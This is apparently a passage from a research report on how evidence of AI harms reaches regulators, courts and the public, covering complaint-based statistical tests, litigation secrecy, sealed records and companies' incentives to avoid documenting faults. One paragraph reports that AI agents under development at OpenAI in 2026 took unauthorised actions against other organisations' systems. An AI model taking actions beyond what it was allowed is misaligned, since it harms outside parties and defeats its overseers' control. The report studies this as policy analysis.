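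To measure how many valid claims disappear, a researcher needs a count of harms that does not depend on anyone suing. For the screening tool, the researcher could draw 1,000 rejected applications at random, ask experienced recruiters to judge them without seeing the scores, and then check how many of the wrongly rejected people had complained or sued. But employers and vendors hold the applications, so an outsider would need their cooperation or a court order.

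### What 347 court cases can show

Court records allow a rough comparison of the kinds of AI dispute that lead to lawsuits. Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni (2025), in *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation*, searched the legal database Westlaw for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm". They found 661 documents, removed 62 that had little to do with AI and 252 duplicates, and sorted the remaining 347 US cases into nine categories.

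The largest category was cybersecurity and data breaches, with 116 cases (33.4%), followed by intellectual property with 61 (17.6%) and exaggerated claims about AI with 59 (17.0%). Employment had 33 cases, privacy had 31, and algorithmic bias had only 19 (5.5%). Raghupathi and colleagues conclude that the debate about AI ethics, which stresses fairness and transparency, does not match the problems that reach court.

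Bias could be the more common harm even though breach cases outnumber bias cases six to one, because notifying victims can increase the number of cases. Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach has exposed certain personal data. The victims get a letter that states what happened and who was responsible, so they don't have to discover either themselves. In the invented example, such a letter would have left all 10,000 people able to complain instead of 500. At the same 5% rate, the regulator would have received 500 complaints instead of 25, with no change in the harm. This arithmetic does not show how much of the gap between breach and bias cases comes from notification, because lawsuits follow different rules from complaints and one breach suit may represent millions of people.

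The categories also overlap, and the nine counts add up to 383. Mobley's suit could belong under bias, employment or both, and would count as one case however many people have joined it. Many of the disputes are not about failures. One well-known group is about whether an AI system can be named as the inventor on a patent, and others are about access to government documents. A company that uses AI can also lose customer data because of an ordinary stolen password.

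The sorting seems reasonably consistent, since two researchers who independently coded a sample of 50 cases reached a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the programs that grouped the cases by vocabulary did not produce a separate cybersecurity topic. Raghupathi and colleagues think this is because breach cases take many procedural forms. They ran their latest search on December 2, 2025, but describe the results as covering litigation through 2024, so it is unclear how many of the chatbot suits from 2025 they include.

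Raghupathi and colleagues acknowledge that Westlaw may underrepresent confidential settlements and arbitration, and that disputes people resolve informally never appear in it. They chose court cases partly because incident databases rely on the press and so favour spectacular failures. That criticism is fair, but court records favour harms that are visible and expensive. A researcher who used both sources could at least see which failures appear in only one.

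### Finding harmed groups from individual reports

One complaint seldom shows discrimination, because the person who complains can't see how the system treated everyone else, but many complaints about the same system might. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test for whether any group appears among the reports more often than expected.

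The test starts with a reference population, meaning everyone who could have filed a report. For the screening tool, this is everyone who applied. The analyst needs to know each group's share of that population, but not who was harmed. If people with career gaps make up 10% of applicants and 30% of complaints, they are overrepresented among complaints by a factor of three.

The analyst chooses a factor, β (beta), above which overrepresentation would be worrying. For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of the reports is less than β times its share of the population. If people with career gaps are 10% of the population and β is 1.5, the analyst tests whether they account for more than 15% of the complaints. The analyst can test many groups at once, including combinations such as women over 50.

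Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator wants an alarm as early as possible. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every new report will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues compare three methods that avoid or reduce this problem. The one that performs best overall works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis.

A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each complaint. At the largest stake the method allows, the money grows by 85% when the complaint comes from someone with a career gap and shrinks by 15% when it doesn't. If such people file exactly 15% of complaints, the bet is fair and the gambler should not expect a profit. If they file 30%, the money roughly doubles with every ten complaints.

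The alarm goes off when the gambler's money reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 10% risk, the gambler needs $200, which would take about 75 complaints. In practice it would take somewhat more, because the method starts by betting nothing and learns how much to bet. The 25 complaints in the earlier example would typically get the gambler to about $6, and New York City's two complaints would be too few to be of any use.

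### From reports to harm

A group can be overrepresented among reports without being harmed more often. To infer harm from reports, Dai and colleagues assume that the ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times as high in the flagged group as in the whole population. The group's risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average. If the test flags a group at β = 1.75, and no group over-reports by more than 25% (b = 1.25), the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

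A second formula estimates how common the harm is within the group, rather than how it compares with the average. Let T be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and F the rate at which unharmed members report, each divided by the average reporting rate in the whole population. If T is larger than F, the share of the group that was harmed is at least (β − F)/(T − F). With β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, this gives 0.5, so at least half the group was harmed. T, F and b can't be calculated from the reports, so the analyst has to estimate them from other data or assume them.

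Dai and colleagues first tried the test on a harm that doctors already understood. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. The researchers took reports of myocarditis from the US government's vaccine database in the order they arrived, and compared the age and sex of the patients with those of vaccinated people. They divided the population into 29 groups.

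With β = 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. The fastest of the three methods flagged the young men on February 22, after 34 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the betting method's first alarm only until April 5. Dai and colleagues suggest that such a test could have identified the problem with less data than scientists used.

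This result is impressive, but the researchers chose myocarditis in advance. An official in early 2021 would have had hundreds of symptoms to consider, though published case reports might have drawn attention to myocarditis. The vaccine database is also much richer than a typical complaints file, because manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events to it. The vaccination data did not give combinations of age and sex, so the researchers had to estimate the size of each group by multiplying its age share by its sex share.

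Dai and colleagues also tested the method on a harder case, mortgage lending. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan decisions in 2019, even among people with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used data on 183,000 applicants at three large lenders and defined the harm as refusing a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to income. They examined 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They had no complaints data, so they simulated who would have complained.

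They tried three complaint patterns. In the first, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those with the weakest finances did. In the second, every rejected applicant complained. The third reversed the first, so the people with the best reason to complain did so least. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting method. Relative risk is how often members of the first group flagged had really suffered the harm, compared with the average.

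| Who complained most | Complaints before the alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Complaints before the alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting method worked well, flagging groups that really had been worse off even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. Misleading complaints set off the alarm sooner, but the groups flagged had suffered somewhat less. Making β stricter, from 1.2 to 1.8, multiplied the number of complaints needed by between 11 and 26. With the first pattern, one of the 100 runs at β = 1.8 had still not raised an alarm after 40,000 complaints.

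The fastest of the three methods was less reliable. When β was 1.6 and most complaints came from people with weak finances, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had a relative risk of only 1.05. A regulator acting on that alarm would have accused lenders of mistreating people who had fared about the same as everyone else.

### When groups complain at different rates

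In the mortgage simulation, a person's likelihood of complaining depended only on their finances. Real people also differ in how much they trust officials, whether they know their rights and how well they write English. Two more invented cases show the effect these differences can have. In each, 100,000 people apply for jobs, a fifth of them over 50, and the tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants.

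| | Same harm, older people complain more | Older people harmed more but complain less |
|---|---|---|
| Older applicants wrongly rejected | 2,000 of 20,000 (10%) | 4,000 of 20,000 (20%) |
| Younger applicants wrongly rejected | 8,000 of 80,000 (10%) | 6,000 of 80,000 (7.5%) |
| Complaints from older applicants | 9 (1 in 222 of those harmed) | 5 (1 in 800) |
| Complaints from younger applicants | 16 (1 in 500) | 20 (1 in 300) |
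| Older people's share of complaints | 36% | 20% |

In the first case, the tool treats both age groups the same, but older people are 20% of applicants and 36% of complainants, an overrepresentation by a factor of 1.8. In the second case, the tool wrongly rejects older people at more than twice the rate of younger people, but older people file 20% of the complaints, which matches their share of applicants, so the test detects nothing unusual.

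Collecting more complaints would not help. If the first tool spread to a hundred times as many applicants, the regulator would have 2,500 complaints, and older people would still file 36% of them. The test would then flag older people with great confidence. An analyst who knew that they over-reported by a factor of 1.8 would use the formula to get 1.8/1.8 = 1, which means no demonstrated extra risk. An analyst who assumed a factor of 1.25 would conclude that older people's risk was at least 44% above average.

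Estimating such factors is itself a research problem. Liu and Garg, whose work Dai and colleagues cite, estimated them for city services from duplicate reports. If five people report a fallen tree in one neighbourhood and only one person reports a similar one in another, residents of the first neighbourhood probably report more readily. The method depends on many people seeing the same problem, so it would not work for job applications, where only the applicant is in a position to report each rejection.

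For hiring tools, a regulator could instead survey a random sample of rejected applicants and ask whether they had suspected the software and whether they had complained. It could also submit test complaints, as the New York auditors did, but in several languages. These would show how many complaints the agency loses, but not how many people never complain.

The reference population can be just as hard to establish. Without ages, which Workday says are missing from the data in Mobley's suit, an analyst could not calculate what share of applicants were over 40. Also, because the test compares groups with each other, it would not detect a tool that wrongly rejected a third of applicants in every group. The basic version of the test treats each report as an independent draw from the same pool, but news of an investigation can bring in more complaints, as it probably did with Tesla's braking.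 If one group reads that news more than others do, its share of the complaints will rise even if the product has not changed. Dai and colleagues say their framework can work without the independence assumption, though the analyst would then need a model of how reporting changes.

A flagged group therefore gives a regulator good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence for imposing a fine. If people with career gaps were overrepresented among complaints, the regulator could demand the tool's scores for all applicants and check directly whether it scored those people lower. The result would then not depend on who chose to complain.

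Tests of this kind cannot account for harms that produce no reports. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was developing or testing took a series of unauthorised actions, some against other organisations' computer systems. The public learned about these incidents largely because OpenAI disclosed them and outside investigators examined them. Members of the public would usually have had nothing to notice, and the affected organisations could not always tell that an AI agent was responsible. The evidence was in OpenAI's own logs, and a complainant would not have known to look there.

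## Who gets to see the evidence, and how soon?

When a complaint or lawsuit does force a company to hand over its logs, they usually go to one official or one team of lawyers. Engineers elsewhere who could check their own products for the same fault aren't involved in the case. In the screening example, a rival vendor would benefit from knowing that a tool had learned to mark down career gaps, but would find out only if someone published the finding.

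### What regulators keep to themselves

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, forbids the EEOC to publish a charge, or anything it learns while investigating one, before a legal proceeding begins. An EEOC employee who publishes a charge risks a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). The EEOC (2024) says the laws on disability, pregnancy and genetic information have the same confidentiality rule. It does not list the age discrimination law, but says the Privacy Act limits disclosure under every law it enforces.

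The person who filed the charge can get a copy of the file after the investigation ends, but only during the 90 days she has to sue, or later if she has sued. The EEOC's *Questions and Answers* also gives the example of two co-workers who file the same kind of charge against the same employer on the same day, neither of whom may see the other's file. This rule follows the U.S. Supreme Court's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Associated Dry Goods Corp* (1981), which treats a person who files a charge as a member of the public for other people's files. If fifty applicants filed charges about one hiring tool, the EEOC could compare all the files, but a researcher could not obtain any of them from the agency.

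What an employer says in conciliation stays secret, even if the case later reaches court, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. The EEOC issues a press release when it files or resolves a suit, but it sues over very few charges.

The Freedom of Information Act normally gives federal agencies 20 working days to answer a request for records, but it doesn't override these rules, because it lets agencies withhold anything that another law makes secret. In September 2025 the National Women's Law Center (2025) appealed after the EEOC cited Title VII to withhold all 11 categories of material in a request. The center argued that such a broad refusal left it no way to write a narrower request. The FTC, which has no similar rule for ordinary consumer complaints, released complaints about ChatGPT to WIRED.

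In Europe, the GDPR does not require authorities to publish their decisions on individual complaints, and an amicable settlement may leave no decision to publish. Ireland's freedom-of-information law covers only the general administration of its Data Protection Commission, so outsiders can't use it to obtain the commission's files on OpenAI. Most of what the public knows about the Schrems and Holmen complaints comes from noyb, which published its own documents.

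### A public database loses its stories

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises US banks and lenders, has been much more open. The law requires it to maintain a complaint database, which anyone has been able to search since 2012. Many entries included a narrative, the consumer's own account of what happened. Researchers looking for AI failures could search the narratives for words like "chatbot" or "algorithm". The other fields, such as the product, the type of problem and the company, seldom show whether software made the decision.

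On August 14, 2026, the bureau announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives and the charts that went with them (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations*, 2026). It still collects and responds to complaints (MyChesCo, *CFPB Ends Public Complaint Narratives, Citing Unverified Claims*). The bureau explained that the narratives, which it does not verify, are a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences" that could mislead consumers and harm companies' reputations (quoted in Orrick, 2026).

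The bureau is right about both weaknesses, but a count of complaints has them too. A researcher who has only the count can't tell whether 500 complaints about a lender describe one software fault or 500 unrelated disputes.

The counts have other problems. Consumers filed nearly five million complaints about credit reports in 2025, and industry groups say bots and credit repair firms exploit the system, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. The bureau now makes people click through three extra pages before complaining, and consumer advocates expect this to reduce submissions (Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026)).

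In a statement from the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026), a campaigner at the consumer group PIRG countered that companies fix problems because complaints are public. The campaigner also said nearly six million people had received some kind of relief after complaining, but that figure doesn't show how many would have received it anyway.

On August 22, Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* found 3,840,115 older complaint narratives still available through the bureau's search system. Researchers may therefore be able to study how people described automated lending up to that summer, but not what they have written since.

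### From the lawyers' files to the courtroom

In a US lawsuit, companies give their documents to the other side's lawyers, not to the court, usually under a protective order. The order does not cover what the plaintiffs already had, so the Raines could publish excerpts of their son's chats. They may not be able to publish OpenAI's internal messages.

When Brooke Melton's parents sued GM, they wanted to warn other drivers about the ignition switch, but an agreed protective order from December 2011 barred them from sharing GM's documents. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) cites a former chief counsel of NHTSA who said the agency could have acted sooner if it had had the evidence.

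Documents kept confidential earlier in a case can still become public when a lawyer attaches them to a motion, because the law presumes that court records are open. Either side can ask the judge to seal them, but most federal courts require a "compelling" reason, a stricter test than the "good cause" needed for a protective order.

Sealing court records can hide a danger from later victims. In October 2000, nine-year-old Gus Barber died in Montana when his mother released the safety on her Remington 700 rifle and it fired. Twelve years earlier, the same model had gone off and wounded a boy 85 miles away. The boy's family had sued, but a federal court had sealed the record, which included evidence that Remington knew of the defect. Gus's father, interviewed for *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026), believes his son might be alive if the record had been open.

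A trial is the surest way to make evidence public, because lawyers have to show it to a jury in open court. That is how outsiders saw many of Meta's documents about teenagers. But only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial, and the others can end first in confidential settlements, as cases against Tesla have.

### How carefully do judges check?

Engstrom and her colleagues used machine learning to find protective orders in the records of 2.2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2012. Judges granted about 96% of the requests that both sides agreed on. Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 such requests, 392 (54%) had never refused one.

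Chance could explain part of the second figure. If every judge refused 4.1% of requests, the overall average, about 35% of judges with exactly 25 requests would have no refusals, and the share would be lower for judges with more requests. The actual figure is 54%, which suggests that some judges hardly ever refuse.

High approval rates could also mean that lawyers ask only for what the law allows. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues read a random sample of 300 approved orders. Only 32% mentioned good cause, and 17% included a reason specific to the case. In at least 78%, judges left the lawyers' proposed text unchanged. Some judges may have discussed their reasons in a hearing that was not transcribed, and some federal courts do not require a separate finding of good cause when both sides agree. But in the three federal circuits that clearly require one, only 24% of the orders mentioned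 good cause.

Agreed protective orders appeared in only 2.8% of all the cases, and in 8.5% of those filed in 2012 in which the defendant had answered the lawsuit. They are probably more common in suits that involve many internal documents, as most suits over AI products will.

The 2026 study found that judges granted at least 90% of requests to seal court records, and that about half of the more than 600 orders the researchers read cited no legal standard. Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of requests met no opposition. A plaintiff who already has a document gains little by fighting to make it public. Outsiders rarely fight for access, though a law clinic got the records unsealed in Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI.

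About 10% of federal cases that reached summary judgment (a ruling on the evidence without a trial) had at least one sealed document, according to ELS Blog's *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026). The share is much higher in the largest product cases, partly because they contain thousands of filings. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) examined the 115 biggest groups of product liability suits that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years, covering nearly 250,000 claims. Judges had sealed information about public health or safety in 55 of the 115, and gave no explanation in 85% of those.

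Reuters (2019) also found that in nearly all of the 55 cases, the plaintiffs' own lawyers had filed the information under seal. They had often agreed to secrecy earlier to get the documents quickly. Regulators could not count on seeing the evidence either, since only three of the 55 cases had protective orders that specifically allowed lawyers to share it (Reuters, 2019).

Sealed evidence can remain hidden for years, as it did in litigation over the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2004 a West Virginia judge ruled that the state's evidence against the drug's maker, Purdue, was strong enough for a trial, and sealed that evidence. The parties settled the same year. The public learned from leaked records in 2016 that Purdue had known the drug often wore off before the advertised 12 hours. In a separate case, a judge refused to let a lawyer send 21 of Purdue's documents to the US drug regulator.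 Purdue told Reuters that it had given the regulator all or most of them.

Reuters counted 245,000 overdose deaths during the 12 years that the evidence was under seal. The secrecy very likely did some harm, because the advertised duration affected the doses that people took. But it can't be blamed for all those deaths, because many of the dead had taken other drugs, and nobody knows how many prescriptions doctors would have changed had they seen the evidence.

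### What a secret settlement buys

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled why companies pay for silence in *Hush money* (1999). In their model, one injured person sues a company that may also have injured a second person, who has so far blamed bad luck. A trial is certain to alert the second person, an open settlement is less likely to, and a secret settlement is the least likely.

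Suppose a second suit would cost the company $1 million, and the second victim has a 40% chance of learning about an open settlement but only a 10% chance of learning about a secret one. The expected cost of the second suit is $400,000 after an open settlement and $100,000 after a secret one, so secrecy is worth up to $300,000 to the company. The first victim can demand a share. Much of that money comes at the expense of the second victim, who is less likely to sue.

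In this model, first victims always gain from having the option of secrecy, and second victims lose. Victims can still gain on average, because secrecy usually leads to more settlements and so saves legal costs. Daughety and Reinganum therefore conclude that neither a general ban nor general permission is best. However, they don't consider that the product may go on injuring people. For a defective AI model that millions still use, those further injuries are likely to be the greatest harm from secrecy.

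They added product safety to a later model, in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005). After selling a product for one period, a company can pay to replace its design with a new one of unknown safety. If buyers can see how many people complained, an unsafe product loses value, so the company bears the full cost of keeping it. It then keeps the old design only if

θ ≥ μ − t/(N × L),

where θ is the probability that the old design causes a buyer no harm, μ is the average for new designs, t is the cost of replacement, N is the number of buyers, and L is the combined cost to buyer and company of each harm.

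If a company has 100,000 buyers, loses $1,000 each time one is harmed, and can spend $2 million to replace its design with a new one that is 95% safe on average, the threshold for replacement is 93% safe. The company would replace a design that harmed 8% of buyers, because a new one would be expected to save $3 million. It would keep one that harmed 6%, because the expected saving would be only $1 million.

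Secrecy weakens this pressure. Buyers can't see the earlier complaints, and injured people can't share evidence, so fewer of them can prove their cases. As a result, average safety is lower in the model. But buyers know that the company settles in secret, so they may buy less. A company that could cheaply prove its openness might therefore choose to be open, though in some conditions it would prefer secrecy even if the proof were free.

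These are theoretical results, not measurements of real companies. They assume that buyers draw sensible conclusions from what they see, which may not hold for a 14-year-old choosing a chatbot. An analyst also should not treat a secret settlement as an admission of fault. Daughety and Reinganum (2002) find that companies with quite different degrees of fault may sign one, which makes it hard for later victims to tell how much a company was to blame.

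### The case for confidentiality

Some evidence should stay private. The chat logs in the Raine case contain a dead teenager's most personal thoughts, and Emma's family would have good reason to object to strangers reading all her messages. Levine (2019), one of the Reuters reporters, told Congress that medical records and genuine trade secrets, such as the recipe for Coca-Cola, deserve protection. Publishing a security flaw before the company has fixed it can also help attackers. They could have copied the exact email that exploited EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot if it had been published before the fix.

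Confidentiality can also help plaintiffs obtain evidence. West Virginia's former chief deputy attorney general told Reuters that the state had agreed to Purdue's confidentiality requests so that it could get the documents and avoid a long fight. If judges had to examine every document before granting protection, companies might fight harder against each request for documents, and a family with little money could run out before the company did. Researchers don't know how large this effect would be.

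Al Cortese, a retired lobbyist for corporate defendants, told Reuters that company files are private and remain so even in a public court case. That position is hard to accept when a judge relied on a document to decide a case, because nobody else can then evaluate the decision.

Most of these arguments justify removing particular details, not hiding whole files. An engineer could learn a lot from a table of error rates for each version of a chatbot without seeing any user's name, the model's code or a working attack. Companies may still object that the table would damage their reputation. If the figures are accurate, that damage is the market pressure in Daughety and Reinganum's model of openness.

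### How old is the evidence when it arrives?

The delays below run from the event to the first substantial public evidence. Where the complaint or charge is the clearest starting point, they run from that instead.

| Case | What became public | Delay | The product by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla crash in Katy, June 2026 | Speed and pedal data from the NTSB | 26 days | FSD still in use |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | Chat excerpts in his parents' pleading | 4 months | GPT-4o still available |
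| Utah mother's complaint about ChatGPT, March 2025 | Her account, through a records request | 7 months | GPT-4o still available |
| ChatGPT's false story about Walters, May 2023 | The judge's findings | 2 years | GPT-3.5 gone from ChatGPT |
| Mobley's EEOC charge, June 2021 | Workday's description of its matching feature | Almost 4 years | Feature still in use |
| Autopilot crash in Key Largo, April 2019 | Crash video and driver's record, around the trial | 6 years | Autopilot changed by a recall |

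These well-known cases are not a fair sample, so their average would mean little. They suggest that evidence arrives fastest when the injured person already has it or an agency can read it directly from the machine. The slowest cases were those where a plaintiff had to extract the evidence from a company. GDPR complaints can also be slow. Holmen's had been open for 20 months by late November 2026 without producing any public technical evidence from OpenAI.

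In recent years, the median time from filing a federal civil suit to trial has been nearly three years, according to the courts' statistics. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about 21 months. A suit filed on the day the model came out would typically have reached trial more than a year after OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT.

Evidence about an old model can still be useful. For example, a developer can turn the link that misled GPT-3.5 into a test for every later model. Evidence about a company's decisions stays useful even longer, because a company that ignored its own warning flags in 2025 may have the same staff and procedures two models later. Late evidence is least useful to people who need to know now whether to stop using a product, because most of them will have moved to another version by the time a jury hears the case.

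### What incident databases inherit

Public databases of AI failures can't recover what regulators and courts keep secret. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says that its first entries came from an existing list of links and from Google searches, in which a researcher read the promising results on the first three pages. It therefore describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents. An EEOC charge that ends in mediation normally won't appear there, nor will a fault described only in a sealed document.

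Secrecy also affects the entries that do appear. A court pleading is usually public on the day of filing, while the company's records may emerge years later or not at all. If the case settles, the entry may remain an allegation forever, even though lawyers on both sides have seen documents that would confirm or refute it. Editors who rely on the press will also miss some corrections, because a new lawsuit over a death attracts more reporters than a ruling on the evidence three years later.

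Editors would inform readers better by including unproven cases and recording whether each is open, settled or decided, and whether any evidence is under seal. Leaving these cases out would avoid some false accusations, but would also omit many real failures that ended in secret settlements. In 2012, such an entry for Brooke Melton's crash could have included her parents' allegations against GM and noted that a protective order covered the company's documents, so readers would at least have known there was more to find.

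## Do lawsuits and complaints make companies record and repair more, or less?

Unsealing a company's files helps only if someone at the company wrote down what went wrong. Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would collect and share their own records, but few have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) largely blames the law for companies' silence. A record of an AI incident describes a harm, which is something a person seeking damages has to prove. A frank internal account of a failure can become a plaintiff's best evidence, so the companies that understand their failures best have the strongest reason not to write about them. McGregor expects the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, with some 2,000 similar suits pending, to make companies more reluctant.

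A company has the strongest incentive to avoid writing a candid report about a fault when it has already withdrawn the faulty product. In an invented example, a chatbot developer faces ten suits over one fault, with a 30% chance of losing $5 million in each. A candid report would raise that chance to 50%, adding $10 million to its expected payments. But the report would also let engineers remove the fault, and each future suit this prevented would save an expected $1.5 million. The report would save money overall if it prevented at least seven suits, and a popular product with an unfixed fault might easily attract more than that. If the developer had already withdrawn the faulty model, the report would save it little and still add the $10 million. The duty to preserve evidence doesn't change this, because it covers only existing records and doesn't require anyone to write an analysis.

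McGregor argues from incentives and does not name a company that stopped keeping records. Companies also have other reasons for not sharing failures, such as embarrassment and trade secrecy. He notes that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the word "harm".

His remedy is for engineers to collect incidents internally and for the company's lawyers to help turn them into new engineering requirements without adding to its liability. He is working on the design with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. Under this scheme, an engineer might receive an instruction to test every release on 500-message conversations, but no account of the teenager whose conversation prompted it.

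### What companies have told staff not to write

In January 2008, General Motors held a training session on recalls for engineers who worked on car interiors. NHTSA (2014) later attached the slides from the session to its settlement with GM over the ignition switch. One slide lists nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid, including absurd ones such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem" and "safety". GM suggested replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

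The trainers were worried about who else might read the documents. They told engineers to imagine their words in a major newspaper and showed them embarrassing memos from other carmakers. In one memo, which lawyers had used at a trial, a DaimlerChrysler manager weighed the pros and cons of a survey that NHTSA wanted on why some vehicles were slipping from park into reverse. The manager listed as a "significant risk" that the survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The memo is an unusually clear example of the concern that lawsuits discourage companies from investigating faults, but the slide doesn't show whether the company did the survey.

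Some of GM's advice would have improved an incident report. The trainers preferred "broke and separated 10mm" to "failed". They praised a driver who noted that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, and criticised one who wrote "this is a lawsuit waiting to happen". But GM also advised against using the words "defect" and "safety". When an engineer leaves them out, colleagues are less likely to notice that they need to decide whether a car has a safety-related defect. Once a carmaker decides that it does, it has five working days to notify NHTSA.

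When NHTSA (2014) announced the settlement, it criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers need. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required GM to pay $35 million for reporting the defect late and to provide training that expressly disavows statements of this kind. However, NHTSA did not show that the word list had delayed the recall. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the delay for GM, found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, but nobody could identify an instruction not to take them.

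Evidence about technology companies is similar. In August 2024 the judge in the US government's competition case over Google Search found that Google had trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create "bad" evidence. That training was about competition law rather than safety, so the evidence about Meta is closer to McGregor's concern. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. According to the documents, after a whistleblower leaked internal research in 2021, Meta suggested that researchers studying sensitive topics, including children, either involve lawyers so that privilege would protect their work, or write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal". Meta replied that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

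A month later, Bloomberg Law reported that a judge in Washington, D.C., had refused to let Meta withhold certain messages as privileged. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted findings. The judge did not rule on whether Meta had harmed anyone.

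These documents are evidence of advice on wording and on how to keep research confidential. We can only infer how many studies Meta's researchers never proposed, and whether chatbot developers behave the same way. It is also an inference that Meta dropped its experiment in which people took a week off Facebook for legal reasons, since Meta says the problem was the method.

Keeping fewer records also carries a legal risk. The law professor Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. A company accused of carelessness will want test records to show the court. In Mark Walters's case, the judge credited OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output. Having no records may not protect a company. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if an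 autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software.

AI companies have also made changes or admissions after being sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors about a year after Megan Garcia's suit, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations on the day the Raines sued. The timing suggests that the suits influenced the companies, but both were also under pressure from the press and politicians.

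### Police departments and hospitals that study their own lawsuits

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied what organisations do with the information in lawsuits against them. Her first study, *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), covered 26 US law enforcement agencies, all under a court-monitored agreement or other outside oversight. In six of them, lawyers defended the lawsuits, the city or an insurer paid, and the agency appeared to learn nothing. The other 20 had to gather some information from lawsuits, but only six of the 26 regularly investigated the allegations or reviewed the evidence. Faulty technology, mistakes and deliberate sabotage undermined many of the efforts.

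Police departments that reviewed the lawsuits against them found problems to fix. Schwartz (2025), in *Monell's Untapped Potential*, describes how reviewers in Portland, Oregon, noticed several claims that night-shift officers at one station had hit people on the head, and a cluster of claims that officers had entered homes without a warrant. The department retrained officers on both, and both kinds of allegation declined. In Los Angeles County, a review of suits against the sheriff's department found that prisoners were getting hurt after staff wrongly assigned them to top bunks. Portland's police auditor also found in 2004 that two-thirds of the suits concerned matters that nobody had raised in a citizen complaint.

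The declines in Portland are encouraging but may be partly due to chance. A department notices a cluster because the number of claims is unusually high, so the next count will often be lower whatever the department does. *Do Police Learn from Lawsuit Data?* (2012) found no correlation, in a dataset of federal civil rights suits, between collecting lawsuit data and better deterrence of such suits. That result isn't decisive either, because most of the departments in Schwartz's study that collected the data did so because an outside authority required it, often after serious misconduct, and because the number of suits depends on lawyers as well as officers.

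Schwartz's *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) acknowledges that suits are slow and biased and cover few incidents. The departments she studied compensated by collecting information at every stage, comparing it with other records and using independent auditors, but few other departments have followed them. When she returned to the subject in 2025, she obtained new information on 20 of the original 26 agencies. Nine reported regularly using lawsuits in this way, though officials in some of those places disputed it.

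An AI company could easily repeat the police's mistake if outside lawyers defend its lawsuits and its engineers never see the files. It would also have more to gain than the police from reading them, because an update to a chatbot reaches everyone who uses it, whereas retraining the night shift changes only one police station.

Hospitals seem to make much more use of lawsuits. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz interviewed 35 people, most of them responsible for managing risk or improving safety in hospitals. She also surveyed members of a national association of more than 5,000 risk managers and other professionals, and 413 replied. More than 95% of respondents reported using information from malpractice suits to improve safety, and 58% said that more than a tenth of claims alerted them to alleged negligence they had not known about.

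The response rate of about 8% is a serious weakness. People who value lawsuits may have been more likely to reply, and respondents were describing their own work. Large hospitals were also overrepresented. In the survey, 41% of hospitals had at least 400 beds, compared with 9% of registered US hospitals. The 95% figure therefore shows that many hospitals learn from suits, but not what share of all hospitals do.

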